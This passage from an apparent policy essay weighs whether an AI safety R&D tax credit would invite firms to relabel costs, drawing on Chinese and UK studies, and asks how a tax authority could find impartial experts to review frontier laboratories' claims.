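Economists have tried to measure relabelling without judging individual projects. The best-known study is *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021) by Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu. Under a Chinese programme, companies certified as high-tech paid 15 percent tax on their profits instead of 25 percent. To qualify, they had to spend at least 3, 4 or 6 percent of their sales on R&D, depending on their size.

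A company with sales of 100 million yuan and a profit of 10 million, for example, must spend 4 million on R&D to meet a threshold of 4 percent of sales. If it spends 3.8 million, it can move 200,000 yuan of office costs into the R&D account and save about a million in tax.

Using tax records, the four economists found that companies bunched just above the thresholds. Other administrative expenses fell abruptly at the same points, as one would expect if companies were moving costs from one account to the other. The economists used these patterns to fit a model of how companies choose their real and reported spending, and estimated that 24.2 percent of reported R&D was relabelled. The tax cut also produced some real research.

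Evidence from Britain is more encouraging. In 2008 the UK raised the size limit for its more generous R&D tax relief, so some medium-sized companies qualified for the first time. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö, Martin, Nguyen and Van Reenen, 2023) compared companies just below the new limit with companies just above it. Those below reported more R&D and also obtained more patents. Relabelling office costs as R&D does not produce patents, so at least part of the extra research must have been real.

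This is consistent with the random enquiries, because the companies near that limit were much larger than the restaurants and care homes that later worried HMRC. A company can also do more research while exaggerating how much it does.

The Chinese result suggests that ARI's proposed credit could encourage relabelling, because a company can claim it only if it spends more than in the year before. Suppose a company spent $100 million on safety last year and $99.9 million this year. It would get nothing. If it relabelled $200,000 of ordinary product testing as safety spending, its total would rise to $100.1 million, and it would receive just over $25 million if the 25 percent credit applies to the whole sum. The UK relief has no such threshold, so relabelling £200,000 there earns relief only on that £200,000. A government could remove most of the incentive to relabel under ARI's version by paying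 only for the increase, in which case the same relabelling would earn $25,000.

### Who could judge a frontier laboratory's claim

None of these cases involved a frontier AI developer, so we can only infer what they imply for one. The most likely problem is that the tax authority would struggle to find someone who is able to judge the claim and has no stake in the answer.

Suppose a laboratory claims £2 million for a new way of detecting when an agent hides its intentions. The inspector needs to know whether an expert could readily have deduced the method from public work. The people best placed to answer have built similar detectors, and many of them work for the laboratory or its competitors. The laboratory's own researchers have a reason to call the method difficult. A competitor's researchers might want the claim to fail, or to succeed if their employer plans a similar claim next year.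 The laboratory would also have good reason not to show its work to a competitor.

University researchers are a better choice, but some of them depend on the same companies for funding, access to models or their next job. The tax authority should ask about these connections before it hands over a file, but it shouldn't disqualify everyone who has worked with a laboratory, since that might leave nobody to choose from.

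Mistakes here would probably favour the largest companies. Beer Express had no expert to call at the tribunal, while a frontier laboratory could send a well-published researcher to defend every project. If HMRC replied with an officer who had never handled such a claim, it would be in the same position as in Get Onbord, with far more money at stake. A start-up with an equally good method could lose because its one specialist had left. The problem would not show up in HMRC's low error rate for large companies, because reviewers who cannot recognise routine work in a specialised field will not record it as an error.

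The Get Onbord panel thought the dispute would have been much simpler if the company had put all its technical evidence in one document early on and HMRC had responded with its own analysis. For frontier safety work, HMRC would need outside help to write such an analysis. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic suggests that specialists can examine confidential evidence and publish a conclusion, even when the company redacts important parts of it.

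A tax authority could keep a list of such specialists, bind them to secrecy and have two of them read each large claim separately. If each took three days at £1,000 a day, the review would cost £6,000, compared with a credit of £500,000 on the £2 million project. The authority could review a random sample of smaller claims in the same way. If the two specialists disagreed about a project, officials would know that the definition was unclear on that point and could publish an anonymised version of the claim as an example for future claimants.
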